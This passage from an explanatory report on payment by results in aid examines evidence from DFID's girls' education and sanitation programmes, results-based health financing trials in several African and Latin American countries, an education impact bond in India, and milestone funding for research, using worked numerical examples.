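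In a later draft, Huillery and Seban (2020) reported that performance had declined even though health workers were working harder. When a scheme pays for each service, extra work that does not attract extra patients earns nothing, and staff may end up working harder for less money. Huillery and Seban concluded in another version, *Performance-Based Financing, Motivation and Final Output in the Health Sector*, that such schemes should take account of workers' motivation and of what providers can do.

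Clist quotes a health worker in Zambia who was much more positive about a scheme under the World Bank's health fund. The worker said that colleagues who used to arrive late now came on time, and that staff carried out procedures in full instead of taking shortcuts. This is one person's account of effort, and it doesn't show whether the staff came to care more about their patients or just wanted the money.

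The Kenyan schools offer a rough test of whether payment does lasting damage. If the prizes had eroded teachers' commitment, their schools might have fallen behind the others once the prizes stopped. A year later, the two groups had almost the same scores on the formula and almost the same share of pupils taking the exam. A small loss could have gone undetected, and exam results are a poor measure of how teachers feel about their work. The prizes were also tea sets and bed linen, which may affect teachers differently from a fee that makes up part of their income.

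### Work that nobody measured

Researchers can detect neglect only in work that someone has recorded. The evidence from Zimbabwe is the number of cases treated, which need not fall if nurses stop listening to patients. Researchers in Kenya counted absences and homework, but could not count every time a teacher stayed behind to help a struggling child.

Staff may be least likely to neglect the work that leaves records. A clinic's supervisor can see a fall in family planning visits in the same register that an evaluator uses, but it's possible that nobody would notice if an experienced midwife stopped advising a younger one. The multitask model predicts that staff will most neglect the work that is hardest to measure, so the lack of decline in recorded services is a poor guide to what happened to unrecorded work.

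The Indonesian survey detected the difference in newborn deaths because families could report them. It measured midwives' care with a checklist, so if the bonus had made midwives less patient or attentive without causing any deaths, the survey would probably have missed the change.

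## How recipients respond to carrying the risk

Even a recipient that reports honestly and serves everyone it should can respond to payment by results by avoiding risk. In its January 2014 slides, DFID described the approach as "transferring risk for delivery" and listed innovation among its potential benefits. But transferring risk can discourage innovation, because new methods are usually riskier than established ones.

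### Why capped payments discourage new methods

Suppose a charity can choose between two teaching methods. The safe one yields 100 units of the result the donor wants. The new one yields 200 units with a probability of 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so on average it yields

0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120

A donor with many projects would prefer the new method, because its results would average about 120 units per project. But suppose the contract pays the charity $1 a unit, up to a target of 100 units. The charity would earn $100 for certain with the safe method, but only $60 on average with the new one, which earns $100 if it works and nothing if it fails. Even a charity that is indifferent to risk would choose the safe method, because it loses the whole payment if the new method fails and earns nothing extra for exceeding the target.

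A modest bonus for exceeding the target would not change the charity's choice. The new method has a 60% chance of success, so a success would have to earn about $167 for the expected payment to match the safe method's $100.

Clist argues that longer contracts should encourage innovation, because a recipient that finds a better method can profit from it for longer. Suppose one year is enough to show whether the new method works, and the charity can go back to the safe one if it doesn't. Its average earnings would then be as follows.

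| Contract | Safe method throughout | New method tried first |
|---|---|---|
| One year, capped at 100 units | $100 | $60 |
| Five years, capped at 100 units a year | $500 | $460 |
| One year, no cap | $100 | $120 |
| Five years, no cap | $500 | $760 |

With a cap, a longer contract cuts the cost of trying the new method from 40% of the fee to 8%, but trying it still never pays. Without a cap, a longer contract raises the gain from trying it from 20% to 52%.

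Small reserves and late payment add to the problem. Suppose each method costs $90 and the donor pays at the end of the year. In a one-year contract with no cap, the new method makes an average profit of $30, against $10 for the safe one, but has a 40% chance of losing the charity $90. A charity with $50 in the bank could not survive that loss, and it has to find the $90 before it earns anything. Chinfatt and Carson (2017) studied this financing problem for DFID in *Supplier Access to Pre-Finance in Payment by Results Contracts*. A charity that dislikes risk will also want extra payment for taking it on.

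The donor can reduce these effects by putting less of the fee at risk. If only $10 of the $100 depends on results, the new method earns $90 + 0.6 × $10, or $96 on average, even with the cap. A charity that cares about its pupils might happily give up $4 for a good chance of doubling what they learn. DFID put about a tenth of the money at risk in a girls' schooling programme and all of it in a water and sanitation programme.

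### The Girls' Education Challenge

DFID launched the Girls' Education Challenge in 2011 with £355 million and aimed to reach one million marginalised girls. The fund supported 37 projects in 18 countries, mostly run by charities, and paid 15 of the projects partly by results. On average, about 10% of a project's funding depended on its results, according to Itad's *Evaluating and verifying payment by results programmes*, and a project that exceeded its targets could earn a reward.

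Results payments depended mainly on learning. Girls took literacy and numeracy tests, and evaluators compared their progress with that of a control group outside the project. PwC, which managed the fund, eventually set the target at a gain of 0.2 standard deviations over the control group, enough to move a girl in the middle of the range past about 8% of the others. According to Tetra Tech's *Lessons from 12 years of evaluation and learning on the GEC* (2025), the test data determined whether a project could receive its results payment.

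This was a much better measure than exam entries, but it had weaknesses. Clist, who had access to the early evaluations, found that their quality varied. Projects had not assigned girls to the two groups at random, and the charities whose income depended on the tests had hired the evaluators themselves.

The *GEC Process Review Report* (Griffiths, Craft and colleagues, 2016) describes a rushed start to the GEC. DFID hired PwC less than two weeks before inviting the first applications, and PwC did not settle the rules on payment by results until April 2013. Many applicants thought the term meant milestone payments. Some therefore agreed to put a high share of their funding at risk, and one project in a conflict zone agreed to risk all of its funding.

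The fund's Innovation Window was for new ideas. Applicants could earn marks for innovation by accepting payment by results, but almost none chose it at first. PwC then strongly encouraged them to accept it, and some felt they had to agree to improve their chances. Many withdrew from payment by results once they understood how much money they could lose and how much work the measurement would take. One withdrew because it did not trust its own data.

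A 2017 study of the fund by Holden and Patch, which Clist cites, found that staff broadly welcomed the focus on learning and its rigorous measurement, which some organisations called a "step change". Staff were very motivated to improve girls' results, but they did not connect this motivation with the payment. Holden and Patch also heard consistently that payment by results had not encouraged innovation and had more likely made organisations more averse to risk.

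Going by the worked example, charities with 10% at stake should have been only mildly cautious, but they took the risk more seriously. Head offices worried more than local offices, and some put their staff under significant pressure. One organisation described the possible loss as a "sword hanging over our heads". Head offices may have been more anxious because they had to cover any shortfall, and withheld money could leave a charity without enough cash to keep working.

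Attendance originally counted as much as learning. But projects struggled to collect reliable attendance data, so in 2014 PwC let them drop it as a paid measure, and most did. After that, attendance affected a charity's results payment only to the extent that it raised girls' test scores.

The charities also had less freedom to change course than the theory of payment by results assumes. A significant change of design could require a contract amendment, and some project teams did not think an amendment worth the effort even when they had learned something new. Clist thought this was a major reason the projects with payment by results adapted no more than those without it. Clist reports that DFID's family planning programme in Kenya had a similar problem, because revising the terms of reference could breach procurement rules.

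People from most projects told Griffiths and colleagues that payment by results had not changed their designs. PwC staff disagreed, saying it had led projects to choose methods more likely to hit their targets. Both groups were giving opinions, mostly before any girl had taken a follow-up test. Griffiths and colleagues worked for Coffey, DFID's evaluation manager for the fund.

The timing supports the projects' account, at least for their original plans, because applicants who did not yet know how DFID would calculate the payments could hardly have designed their projects around them. Payment by results is more likely to have discouraged later changes. But some projects may also have been bolder because they did not know the rules. One respondent said that, with clearer rules at the start, the project would have looked for a target group in which change was easier and faster.

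That would have defeated much of the fund's purpose. Brookings' *What the UK's evaluation of girls' education got right and wrong* points out that DFID aimed for the hardest-to-reach girls, who may need riskier methods. Griffiths and colleagues found that projects were reaching marginalised girls but not systematically the most marginalised. They blamed this partly on DFID's early preference for reaching many girls at a low cost per girl, so payment by results was not the only pressure towards easier cases.

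DFID had also asked for caution in other ways. The largest part of the fund, the Step Change Window, was for organisations with strong evidence that their methods worked quickly and could expand. A third part, for partnerships with companies, had no payment by results and required partners to contribute their own money. Griffiths and colleagues considered its projects innovative, but they cost a great deal per girl, and some needed electricity, which the most marginalised girls often lack. The companies differed from the charities in too many ways for comparing them to show the effect of payment by results, but their projects do show that innovation could also work against DFID's aim of reaching the poorest girls.

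Projects in fragile states argued that control groups raised ethical, security and practical problems, and DFID stopped requiring them there. The Girls' Education Challenge acknowledged in *What we are learning* that payment by results was difficult to apply in such places.

### WASH Results

The three suppliers in WASH Results, the water, sanitation and hygiene programme, had far more to lose. Their contracts were worth roughly £20 million to £25 million each, and DFID paid nothing up front. In the output phase, which ran until the end of 2015, suppliers earned money for activities and for outputs such as access to latrines. In the outcome phase, from January 2016 to March 2018, they earned it almost entirely for outcomes, such as whether people were still using the latrines.

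e-Pact found that the suppliers met the vast majority of their output targets, often by a wide margin. They also met most of their outcome targets, with modest shortfalls in a few areas. DFID gave the programme an A or A+ in every annual review.

Suppliers had planned to overshoot their targets as insurance. For example, a supplier that must deliver results in 100 villages and expects one in five to fall short would start work in 125. The contracts had penalties but no bonuses, so a supplier that did better than expected earned nothing extra, although it could sometimes use a surplus in one area to offset a shortfall in another. e-Pact thought this arrangement might place an undue burden on suppliers.

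DFID probably paid for some of the surplus through the contract price. Suppliers told e-Pact that they had learned to manage risk by including a contingency fund and allowing for rising costs and for partners who might fail to deliver. They also recommended realistic targets, reliable partners and tested approaches. These practices are sensible, but they involve little of the experimentation that advocates of payment by results had hoped for.

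The suppliers were also cautious in their choice of methods. All three relied overwhelmingly on proven approaches and existing relationships. SNV, for instance, brought to Africa and Nepal a sanitation programme it had been running in Asia since 2009. e-Pact found several cases in which suppliers adapted their work as they went, but no approach new to the sector.

Suppliers proposed their own indicators, negotiated separately with DFID over what it would pay for, and appreciated the flexibility they had during the work. But senior managers kept most of this freedom to themselves and managed field teams tightly, so the people most likely to notice that a method was failing in a particular village had the least power to change it.

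Splitting the programme into two phases also had a drawback. A 2016 DFID review, cited by Clist, found that some suppliers had started to think about outcomes only after delivering their outputs. DFID had not intended this, and said it would look at how it had explained the programme's structure. A supplier with a deadline for building latrines and no payment yet for their use has an obvious reason to leave the question of use until later. e-Pact concluded that paying for outcomes had helped to keep services working, but that DFID could have paid for them without formal phases.

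It is hard to say how much of the suppliers' success or caution came from the payment terms. e-Pact warned that WASH Results was "not a clean test" of payment by results. Suppliers had made many of their decisions before the negotiations over indicators, and the 2015 deadline left little time to try anything unfamiliar. The programme's prominence also brought it unusual attention from managers, which a routine contract might not get. Suppliers also did some unpaid work because they believed in it or feared for their reputations.

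e-Pact judged that putting 100% of the money at risk was "neither necessary nor optimal". In its comparison of the two programmes, Itad also suggested that the contrast between 10% and 100% might hide some similarities. The Girls' Education Challenge paid for inputs separately and did not call this payment by results. WASH Results paid for start-up activities that suppliers could largely control, and counted the money as results payments. In two cases, DFID also ended up sharing the loss when outside events disrupted the work of Oxfam's group, after lengthy negotiations because the contract did not say who should bear it. The suppliers' real risk was therefore smaller than the headline figure suggests, though still much larger than the charities' risk in the girls' programme.

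### Who is willing to bid

The organisations most worried about the risk may never sign a contract, so evaluators don't see how they would have responded. Some private firms stayed away from WASH Results because the rules were unclear, and a few organisations in the Girls' Education Challenge said they would have reconsidered applying if they had understood the measurement requirements.

Unclear terms may also favour bidders who misjudge the risk. Suppose a project costs $90, the donor pays only if it reaches its target, and the true chance of doing so is 70%. A careful bidder needs a fee of at least

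$90 / 0.7 ≈ $129

just to break even. A bidder who believes that success is certain could offer to do the work for $90. If the donor chooses on price, it will pick the second bidder, who will lose $27 on average. The project that accepted 100% payment by results in a conflict zone had made a mistake of this kind, although nothing suggests that it won its grant on price.

A recipient that discovers too late how much it stands to lose has few good options. Clist quotes the development scholar Robert Chambers, who listed the options as pulling out, going bankrupt, begging for clemency, relaxing the checks, glossing the reports or lying. The first two harm the people the project serves, and the rest bring back the inflated results that verification is meant to prevent.

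### When caution is what the donor wants

A safe method may well be the right one. In the worked example the new method was better on average, but many new methods are worse than the ones they replace. If this one had averaged 80 units instead of 120, the charity's caution would have saved the donor money. Neither e-Pact nor Holden and Patch showed that a bolder method would have produced more clean water or better reading. DFID wanted to reach millions of people by a fixed date, so it was reasonable to choose a supplier with a tested approach and reliable partners. When an experiment fails, the people relying on the project suffer as well as the charity.

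The case against caution rests partly on what other projects could learn. Suppose a donor funds ten projects, and a new method has only a 30% chance of yielding 200 units, so that it averages 60 against 100 for the safe one. Trying it in one project for a year costs 40 units on average. But if it works there, and would work equally well elsewhere, the other nine projects can adopt it and gain 100 units each. That possibility is worth

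0.3 × 9 × 100 = 270

units a year on average from then on. The donor should want the trial, but a charity that earns money only for its own results will not want to run it. The donor would have to pay for the trial in some other way, such as a grant.

Donors had also hoped that recipients would use their freedom to adapt as they went along, even if they didn't innovate. Clist found little sign of greater freedom or more innovation across 20 DFID programmes. The main exception was the World Bank's health fund, where a review found that clinics in Argentina, Afghanistan, Cameroon, Zambia and Zimbabwe had gained more control over their own affairs. DFID had already recognised in its *Payment by Results Strategy* that organisations might at first lack the planning experience or confidence to use such freedom.

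Freedom can also cost recipients money if they use it badly. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, health facilities under the fee-for-service scheme cut the prices they charged patients, which was a plausible way to attract more of them, but demand did not increase. Clist reports that the facilities ended up earning 42% less than those in the comparison group, and their staff 34% less. Clist attributes this to problems in the scheme's design as well as poor decisions, so the risks of experimenting don't explain all of the loss. But staff who had lived through it would have good reason to be more careful next time.

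### Letting an investor carry the risk

Educate Girls, an Indian charity that works to get girls into school, took part in a development impact bond in the Bhilwara district of Rajasthan. The UBS Optimus Foundation invested the money, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to pay for the results. Slobig (2017), in *World's First Development Impact Bond for Education*, explains that the charity avoided the financial risk because it received working capital upfront. The charity could still lose its reputation if the project failed.

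The bond ran for three years and rewarded the enrolment of out-of-school girls and the progress of girls and boys in English, Hindi and mathematics. IDinsight's *Educate Girls DIB Final Evaluation Report* (2018) compared pupils in the charity's schools with those in control schools, using a test scored out of 16. By the end, the charity's pupils had gained 1.08 levels more on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The charity had also enrolled 92% of the 837 eligible girls, or 116% of its target.

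Most of the learning gain came in the third year, when the advantage over the control schools, summed over all pupils, was 6,045 levels, compared with 1,461 in the first year and 1,434 in the second. Educate Girls wrote in Alliance magazine that a midline evaluation had shown its field workers were struggling to teach English, so it changed the curriculum within the year. It also moved staff to where they were most needed. The charity said a traditional grant would have tied it to the activities in its original budget, whereas under the bond it was judged on whether it achieved its outcomes.

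This is the adaptation that cash on delivery was supposed to encourage, and the pattern of results fits the charity's account. But staff may instead have become more experienced or made a special effort in the last year. IDinsight's comparison shows that the charity's work raised test scores. Like the evaluation in Nepal, it does not show whether a flexible grant would have done as well. Payment also depended on the test, so pupils may not have improved as much in anything it did not cover.

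The project was small. Alliance magazine put it at 144 villages in one district, and all the eligible girls would fit into one large secondary school. It still needed an investor, a donor willing to pay for results and a controlled trial, all of which take money or time that could have gone into more teaching. *Education impact bonds*, a broader study of such contracts, notes that empirical evidence on them remains limited. Funders have continued to pay for learning in a similar way. Turner (2026), in *Learning from the Sierra Leone Education Innovation Challenge*, describes a three-year contract that paid five organisations according to how much more their pupils learned than pupils in control schools.

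The incentive to be cautious remains when an investor carries the risk. If the donor's payment has a cap, the investor in the worked example would also earn more on average from the safe method, and might press the charity to use it. An investor with other assets can survive a failure that would close a small charity, but the staff may still feel the strain of being judged on results. In UKFIET's *Outcomes incentivised funding improves results for both enrolment and learning*, Educate Girls praised the bond while acknowledging the "intense pressure" it put on the team.

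## Whether payment by results does better than ordinary aid

To judge payment by results, a donor needs to compare it with an ordinary grant of the same size. Suppose, with invented figures, that clinics in a poor district vaccinate 40% of children with no extra money, 50% with a grant, and 52% if they have to earn the same sum by vaccinating. An evaluator who compares the clinics paid by results with those that get nothing will find a gain of 12 percentage points, but ten of those come from the money itself and only two from tying it to results.

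The donor also has to pay for verification. If the grant costs $100,000 and verification adds $20,000, the donor could have given the clinics a $120,000 grant instead. At the same rate of return, that would also raise vaccination by 12 points. So in this example, the results condition would have to increase the grant's effect by more than a fifth to be worth having.

Few evaluations compare payment by results with ordinary aid. Clist found that they often mix up the effect of extra money with the effect of paying for results, as in Nepal, where evaluators compared the training scheme with no scheme. The same problem affects the evidence from Honduras on the Salud Mesoamérica Initiative, a health partnership between donors and national governments. *Evidence on the effect of results-based funding in Salud Mesoamerica Initiative* (Bernal, 2018) reports that the programme made prenatal care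 more timely and improved the treatment of complications in childbirth. But the programme combined upfront funding, technical assistance and payments for results, and the study measured their combined effect.

### El Salvador and northern Uganda

The initiative's work in El Salvador comes closer to the right comparison. The government introduced the same community health programme in 98 municipalities, with three kinds of funding. Conventional aid paid for inputs in 54 municipalities, and national funds paid for the programme in 30. In the other 14, Salud Mesoamérica made part of its money depend on whether the government met targets for maternal and child health, as measured by outsiders. Its technical assistance covered the whole country, so this assistance cannot easily explain a difference between the groups.

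*Is Results-Based Aid More Effective than Conventional Aid?* (2018), by Bernal, Celhay and Martinez, compares how the use of services changed in each group. Relative to the municipalities with national funding, preventive health services increased by 19.8% under conventional aid and by 42% under results-based aid. Bernal and his co-authors concluded that the results condition roughly doubled the effectiveness of aid. That means it doubled the gain, not the amount of care. If both percentages refer to the same starting level, the results-based municipalities ended up with

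1.42 / 1.198 ≈ 1.19

times the preventive services of the conventional ones, or about 19% more.

Most of the increase was in the services for mothers and children that the contract rewarded, but men and elderly people also received more care. The apparent reason is that national officials built health facilities and hired qualified staff more quickly in these municipalities. A clinic that earns a bonus can't do either by itself, which is an argument for paying governments.

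This is the most favourable evidence for results-based aid, but it covers only 14 municipalities, and they were not chosen at random. The same national authorities were responsible for all three groups. If they sent scarce doctors to the 14 municipalities first, the others may have waited longer, which would make results-based aid look more effective than it was. The researchers had no data on final health outcomes, although Bernal reported suggestive evidence that fewer women went into hospital with conditions that good primary care can prevent.

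In northern Uganda, DFID paid private non-profit health providers according to several measures of clinical performance, while a nearby region received conventional funding for inputs. Clist reports an evaluation by Valadez and colleagues (2015), which found that the region paid by results earned 50% of the available performance points and the other region 20%. He credits the evaluators with at least trying to separate the effect of the payment method from the effect of the money.

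DFID did not assign the two regions at random, so they may have differed in other ways. The points also seem to have covered the kind of clinical performance that the contract rewarded, so we may learn little from them about the rest of the clinics' work. Quality of care remained a concern in both regions.

### Bonuses for clinics compared with unconditional grants

The World Bank's health schemes provide stronger evidence, because several of them gave some clinics money without a results condition. Donors and governments have put more than $2.5 billion into what the Bank calls performance-based financing, according to *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, 2022). Clinics are paid for the services they provide, and usually also get their own budget, freedom to decide how to spend it, and more supervision. Under the alternative, direct facility financing,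 clinics get the budget and the freedom but not the performance pay.

De Walque and colleagues pooled data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Performance-based financing and direct funding both often did notably better than the existing system, in which a clinic may have no operating budget. But performance-based financing did better than direct funding on only one outcome, the share of women giving birth in a health facility. This held even where the directly funded clinics received much less money.

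The largest of these trials, in Nigeria, covered more than nine million people. *Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) describes how 52 districts were randomly assigned to the two schemes. Clinics in both groups received equal operating grants and had the same control over their spending. Clinics in one group could also earn bonuses for the quantity and quality of their services, and they received $2 for every $1 that went to the others.

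After three years, the share of births in health facilities was ten percentage points higher in the districts with bonuses. The bonus districts did slightly worse on vaccination and children's use of mosquito nets, though the evidence for a difference was weak. Twenty-one of 26 measures of the quality of care improved under both schemes relative to districts outside the trial.

The clinics with bonuses received more money, which gave them an advantage if money does any good by itself. Their failure to do better on most outcomes therefore counts strongly against making payment conditional on results. Their success with births is harder to interpret, because the extra money could have caused it.

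*Does dosage matter?* (Loha, Somville and colleagues, 2026) compares a new study from Tanzania with earlier ones that differed in how much money each group received.

| Country | Money for the group paid by results | What it achieved beyond direct funding |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | The same | Better health services |
| Cameroon | The same | No such gain |
| Zambia | Twice as much | No meaningful gain |
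| Nigeria | Twice as much | More births in health facilities, but little else |
| Tanzania | Considerably more | Improvement in 36 of 71 outcomes |

The two comparisons with equal funding had different results. In the Indonesian village experiment, the bonus mainly brought health gains forward by about a year. *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* (Zeng, Shepard and colleagues, 2018) studied 30 districts in three groups, which received results-based funding, extra funding without conditions, or no extra funding. Khanna and colleagues take the Zambian evidence to suggest that unconditional funding may be better value, because nobody has to visit clinics to verify what they did.

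### More money or stronger incentives?

The Tanzanian study is the most recent and seems the most favourable to payment by results. From 2016, eight districts in the Mwanza region paid health facilities a quality-adjusted fee for each of 14 services. A simpler scheme of direct funding later covered the whole country, including six districts in the Mara region that served as the comparison. Loha and colleagues followed 150 facilities and surveyed more than 3,000 households over four years.

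Health care improved almost everywhere, but more in Mwanza. Mothers there were more likely to start antenatal care early, clinics had more drugs in stock, and patients waited less. Mwanza improved clearly more than the comparison districts on 14 of the 24 outcomes the scheme directly rewarded and 22 of the 47 it did not. Only the use of family planning did worse than in the comparison districts, which could have been due to chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. When they used a stricter method that allowed for similarities within districts, the number of clear improvements fell from 36 to 26.

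However, the simpler scheme paid out only about half as much as the results scheme. It also based part of its funding on the services clinics provided and the medicines they had in stock, so the comparison was between stronger and weaker incentives. Witter, Bertone and colleagues (2021) had already asked whether the two were a false dichotomy in *Performance-based Financing versus “Unconditional” Direct Facility Financing*.

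Loha and colleagues thought the additional money had probably mattered most. They asked the people in charge of clinics to divide coins among nine possible reasons for the improvement, and more money for the clinic received almost twice as many coins as bonuses for staff. Health workers could name only about half of the 14 services that earned fees, so few can have been working systematically through the list. Absenteeism did not fall, although staff bonuses depended partly on attendance. Job satisfaction rose, mainly because the workers' buildings were in better condition.

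Community health workers, by contrast, could remember all three activities that earned them money. One was escorting pregnant women to a health facility to give birth. The average number of women they escorted in three months rose from 2.5 to 11.4 in Mwanza, a much larger rise than in Mara. But the scheme did not increase the share of women who gave birth in a facility, and the workers had apparently escorted women who would have gone anyway. An evaluator who counted only the women escorted would have called the scheme a great success.

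Bonuses may add so little to the quality of care because health workers often lack the means to provide better care. De Walque and colleagues examined antenatal appointments in five African countries and found that staff carried out about 50% to 60% of the steps the World Health Organization considers essential. At most a third of the shortfall was "idle capacity", meaning that the worker had the knowledge and equipment for a step but did not do it. The rest was due to missing equipment, drugs or training.

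Take a clinic that completes 55% of the steps. A bonus that eliminated all its idle capacity would raise this by at most

1/3 × 45 = 15

points, to 70%. In practice the schemes in Cameroon and Nigeria did little to reduce idle capacity, and in some respects increased it. One possible reason is that clinics bought new equipment that staff then failed to use. The schemes' larger effects were on equipment and supplies, which a clinic can buy just as well with a grant.

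Births in health facilities may be an exception because schemes pay more for them than for other services. In de Walque and colleagues' Nigerian example, a clinic might earn $12 for a birth, $1.20 for an antenatal visit and $0.80 for a fully immunised child. But births also earned the highest fee in Tanzania, and the scheme there had no effect on them. Tanzania may have had less room for improvement, because the share of births in facilities was rising quickly without the scheme.

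Donors can also pay patients instead of clinics. A review by Neelsen and others (2021), reported by De Walque and colleagues, compared performance-based financing with vouchers for health care and with cash payments to families who use it. All three had modest average effects, mostly between 2 and 7 percentage points. Cash payments did clearly better for antenatal visits, but the review found no clear difference on the other services. The schemes cost different amounts to run, so a donor would need to know the cost of each gain before choosing, but very few studies have compared the costs.

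### Clist's verdict on DFID's programmes

Clist found about the same mix of success and failure in the eight programmes he reviewed as in other aid. He saw little innovation and little extra freedom for recipients. Dan Honig (2014) had also found no more autonomy in World Bank projects that paid for results than in others.

The main benefit Clist saw was that people concentrated on what a scheme paid for when it was something that was really holding a programme back. The charities in the Girls' Education Challenge, for instance, focused more on what girls were learning. The effects on morale were mixed. An evaluation in Zambia found large gains in health workers' satisfaction, but staff in Zimbabwe were more likely to report burnout where clinics were paid by results.

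A scheme can also focus attention on the wrong problem. In Afghanistan, staff motivation seemed to improve under a scheme that rewarded clinics for providing services, but the scheme did too little to address what kept patients away. Under a grant, the donor could have moved money to that problem. A results contract is harder to redirect because the recipient needs to know in advance what will earn money. Clist therefore argues that a donor may need more information to design a results contract than to give ordinary aid. Advocates of cash on delivery had hoped that donors would need less, because they could leave such problems to the recipient.

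Clist concluded that donors should use payment by results in one of two forms, which he calls "big" and "small".

| | Big | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Large | Small |
| Measure | Excellent, and preferably an outcome | Fair, and possibly an output |
| Complexity and verification | The measure can be complex and costly to verify | The measure must be very simple and cheap to verify |
| Recipient | Mostly governments or firms, free to change their plans | Mostly charities or firms, under more standard procedures |
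| Contract | Long, with repeated payments for one measure | Can be shorter |
| Withholding money | Essential | Less important |
| Most important to design well | The measure | The project |

The big form relies on the recipient to find a better way of working, so the reward must be large enough to make the search worthwhile, and the measure must be reliable enough to base that reward on. (Clist's summary of his framework lists a "low signal/noise ratio" as a point in favour of payment by results, but his argument requires a high one, and elsewhere he treats a low ratio as a sign of a poor measure.) The small form adds a modest payment to a project that already has a sound design, mainly to draw attention to one part of it. It can use a weaker measure because less money depends on the result.

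Clist claims, plausibly, that programmes between the two do worse than traditional aid. A small payment attached to a complicated formula creates work for everyone but gives the recipient little reason to learn the formula. A large payment under a short contract exposes the recipient to risk without giving it time to profit from a new method. DFID's contract with Ethiopia was complicated and short, and its payments were small for a national government.

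Clist's evidence for the claim is mostly indirect. The Ethiopian and Rwandan evaluators found no benefit they could attribute to the contracts, which had costs that a grant would have avoided. But neither evaluation compared the contract with a grant of the same size. Of the eight programmes, Clist describes the comparison with conventional aid in most detail for northern Uganda, a programme he classes as small, and there payment by results did better. The claim is a reasonable inference from theory and disappointing results, but nobody has tested it directly.

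The case for the small form has weakened since he wrote. His examples were northern Uganda, the training scheme in Nepal and the World Bank's health fund, for which only seven evaluations were then available. De Walque and colleagues had 22, and they doubted that performance pay was worth its cost in poorly funded, centralised health systems. They noted that evidence from Argentina and Nigeria suggests the bonuses may work mainly because staff learn from them which services matter. If so, a supervisor might get much the same effect by telling them directly, without paying bonuses and verifying every claim.

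### Has anyone tried cash on delivery?

Advocates of cash on delivery can object that most of this evidence comes from programmes that didn't follow their design. Clist found no programme that combined the long contract, large payments and freedom of method that the design requires. The evaluators in Rwanda thought the short contract might explain the weak response even better than the small payments. Elsewhere, donors promised recipients freedom but then applied their usual procedures, sometimes adding new financial controls.

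Clist accepts this account of what happened but calls the objection naïve. Donors keep contracts short because their own budgets and priorities change. They control how recipients spend money because they have to answer for it, and they find it hard to withhold aid. These constraints affect every kind of aid, and Clist argues that a donor that could escape them could make its ordinary programmes work better too. Recent British experience supports him, since DFID closed in 2020, before a five-year contract signed in 2016 would have ended.

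In his reply, Clist explains why donors rarely follow the design, but he does not show that it would fail if they did. Knowing that donors rarely follow it may be enough for a minister planning next year's budget. Some of the constraints are less rigid than he suggests, since the World Bank's health fund and WASH Results both loosened the usual controls on recipients. In El Salvador, the government seems to have responded strongly even though only part of the money depended on results.

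If advocates can blame every disappointing trial on a departure from the design, no evidence can count against the design. To make the idea testable, they would have to say in advance what payment size and contract length they would accept as a fair trial. The trial would also need a comparison group of governments or districts given the same money and freedom but not paid by results.

The trials in clinics come close to this at a lower level, and their findings don't fully support either side. Birdsall and Savedoff wanted cash on delivery mainly because it would change the relationship between donor and recipient. The clinics with direct funding benefited from having their own money and more say over how to spend it, which supports Birdsall and Savedoff's view that ordinary aid controls recipients too closely. But these clinics got most of the benefit without a payment for each result. A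 donor could apparently give clinics more control without paying for each birth or vaccination, provided it still supervised them and checked their accounts.

This may not be true of governments. A ministry already has a budget and considerable freedom, so giving it more of both may change less than giving them to a clinic that had neither. El Salvador's experience suggests that a results condition can speed up decisions only a ministry can make. But a ministry depends on many people who may never see the money. The researcher Elisabeth Paul argued in 2015 that results-based aid would probably disappoint because a donor can't easily give everyone who influences an outcome a reason to improve it.

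In *Does Results-Based Aid Change Anything?* (Center for Global Development, 2015), Perakis and Savedoff used four case studies to examine how payment by results might work: through financial interest, attention, accountability and the recipient's discretion. The evidence for attention is the most consistent, but it comes mostly from staff accounts. Discretion helped clinics, but they could have had it without payment by results. Financial interest has mattered more to charities than to governments, for which the sums were often too small.

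### Why donors struggle to withhold money

Financial interest also depends on whether the recipient believes that failure will cost it anything. Suppose a donor offers a government $100 for each additional pupil who finishes school, and the government thinks there is a 60% chance of getting the same money through another programme if it fails. The pupil is then worth only

(1 − 0.6) × $100 = $40

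to the government. Raising the price to $250 would restore the original incentive, but the donor would have to pay $250 for every success.

Governments have reason to expect this leniency. Clist cites Jakob Svensson (2003), who showed that donors typically found it hard to withhold aid under earlier agreements that made it conditional. Donor officials are under pressure to spend their budgets, and they may also find that the country that missed its targets is the one whose people most need help. They gain by sounding strict before signing, but once the results are in, it's often easier to find a reason to pay.

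Even if the donor refuses to pay under the contract, the recipient may not lose the money. In Rwanda, the evaluators reported that it was unclear how DFID used the funds the government had failed to earn. If DFID spent them on other projects in the country, Rwanda would have lost some control over the money but perhaps not much of the benefit.

A donor's threat to withhold money for poor results is more believable if the money would go to someone else. In the Indonesian experiment, neighbouring villages competed for a fixed sum, so officials could penalise a village for poor results and still spend the whole sum on the others. A donor could set up a similar fund for several governments, but it would have to give up the fixed price promised under cash on delivery. A government that met its own target could still lose money because others did better, and this unpredictable income would make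 a five-year reform harder to plan.

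## What happens when research is paid by milestones and prizes

A nurse who vaccinates a child knows in advance what counts as success, but a researcher looking for a new vaccine may not know whether one is possible. A failed trial can still be useful, because it can save other laboratories from trying the same thing. The value of a discovery may also become clear only years later, after the contract that paid for it has ended. These differences make it hard to pay for research by results, since a researcher who has done everything well may have nothing to deliver.

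### What a milestone can do

Suppose a laboratory seeking a vaccine against a livestock disease plans to test three candidates in sheep during its first year. The funder could treat the test purely as a planning milestone, where the team reports what happened and revises its plans, and its funding continues regardless. It could instead release the second year's money once the team has run the test and shared the results, whatever they are. Or it could release the money only if at least one candidate protects the sheep.

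The last condition gives the laboratory a reason to choose candidates that are more likely to work. A small variation on an existing vaccine may be likely to give some protection, while a new kind of vaccine might give much more but will probably fail. A team that needs the second instalment to pay its staff will favour the variation. Paying for a completed test avoids this problem, though a team could run a careless test and still collect the money.

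With a prize, the funder pays only for a finished result, and competitors finance their own work. The funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, and pays nothing if every team fails. With an advance purchase commitment, the funder promises to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it.

### Why exploration needs room for failure

Under a capped contract, even a charity that is indifferent to risk may avoid a promising new method. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models what kind of contract would encourage a worker to try one. The worker has two periods, and in each can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is better than the familiar one. If it fails, the worker can go back to the familiar method.

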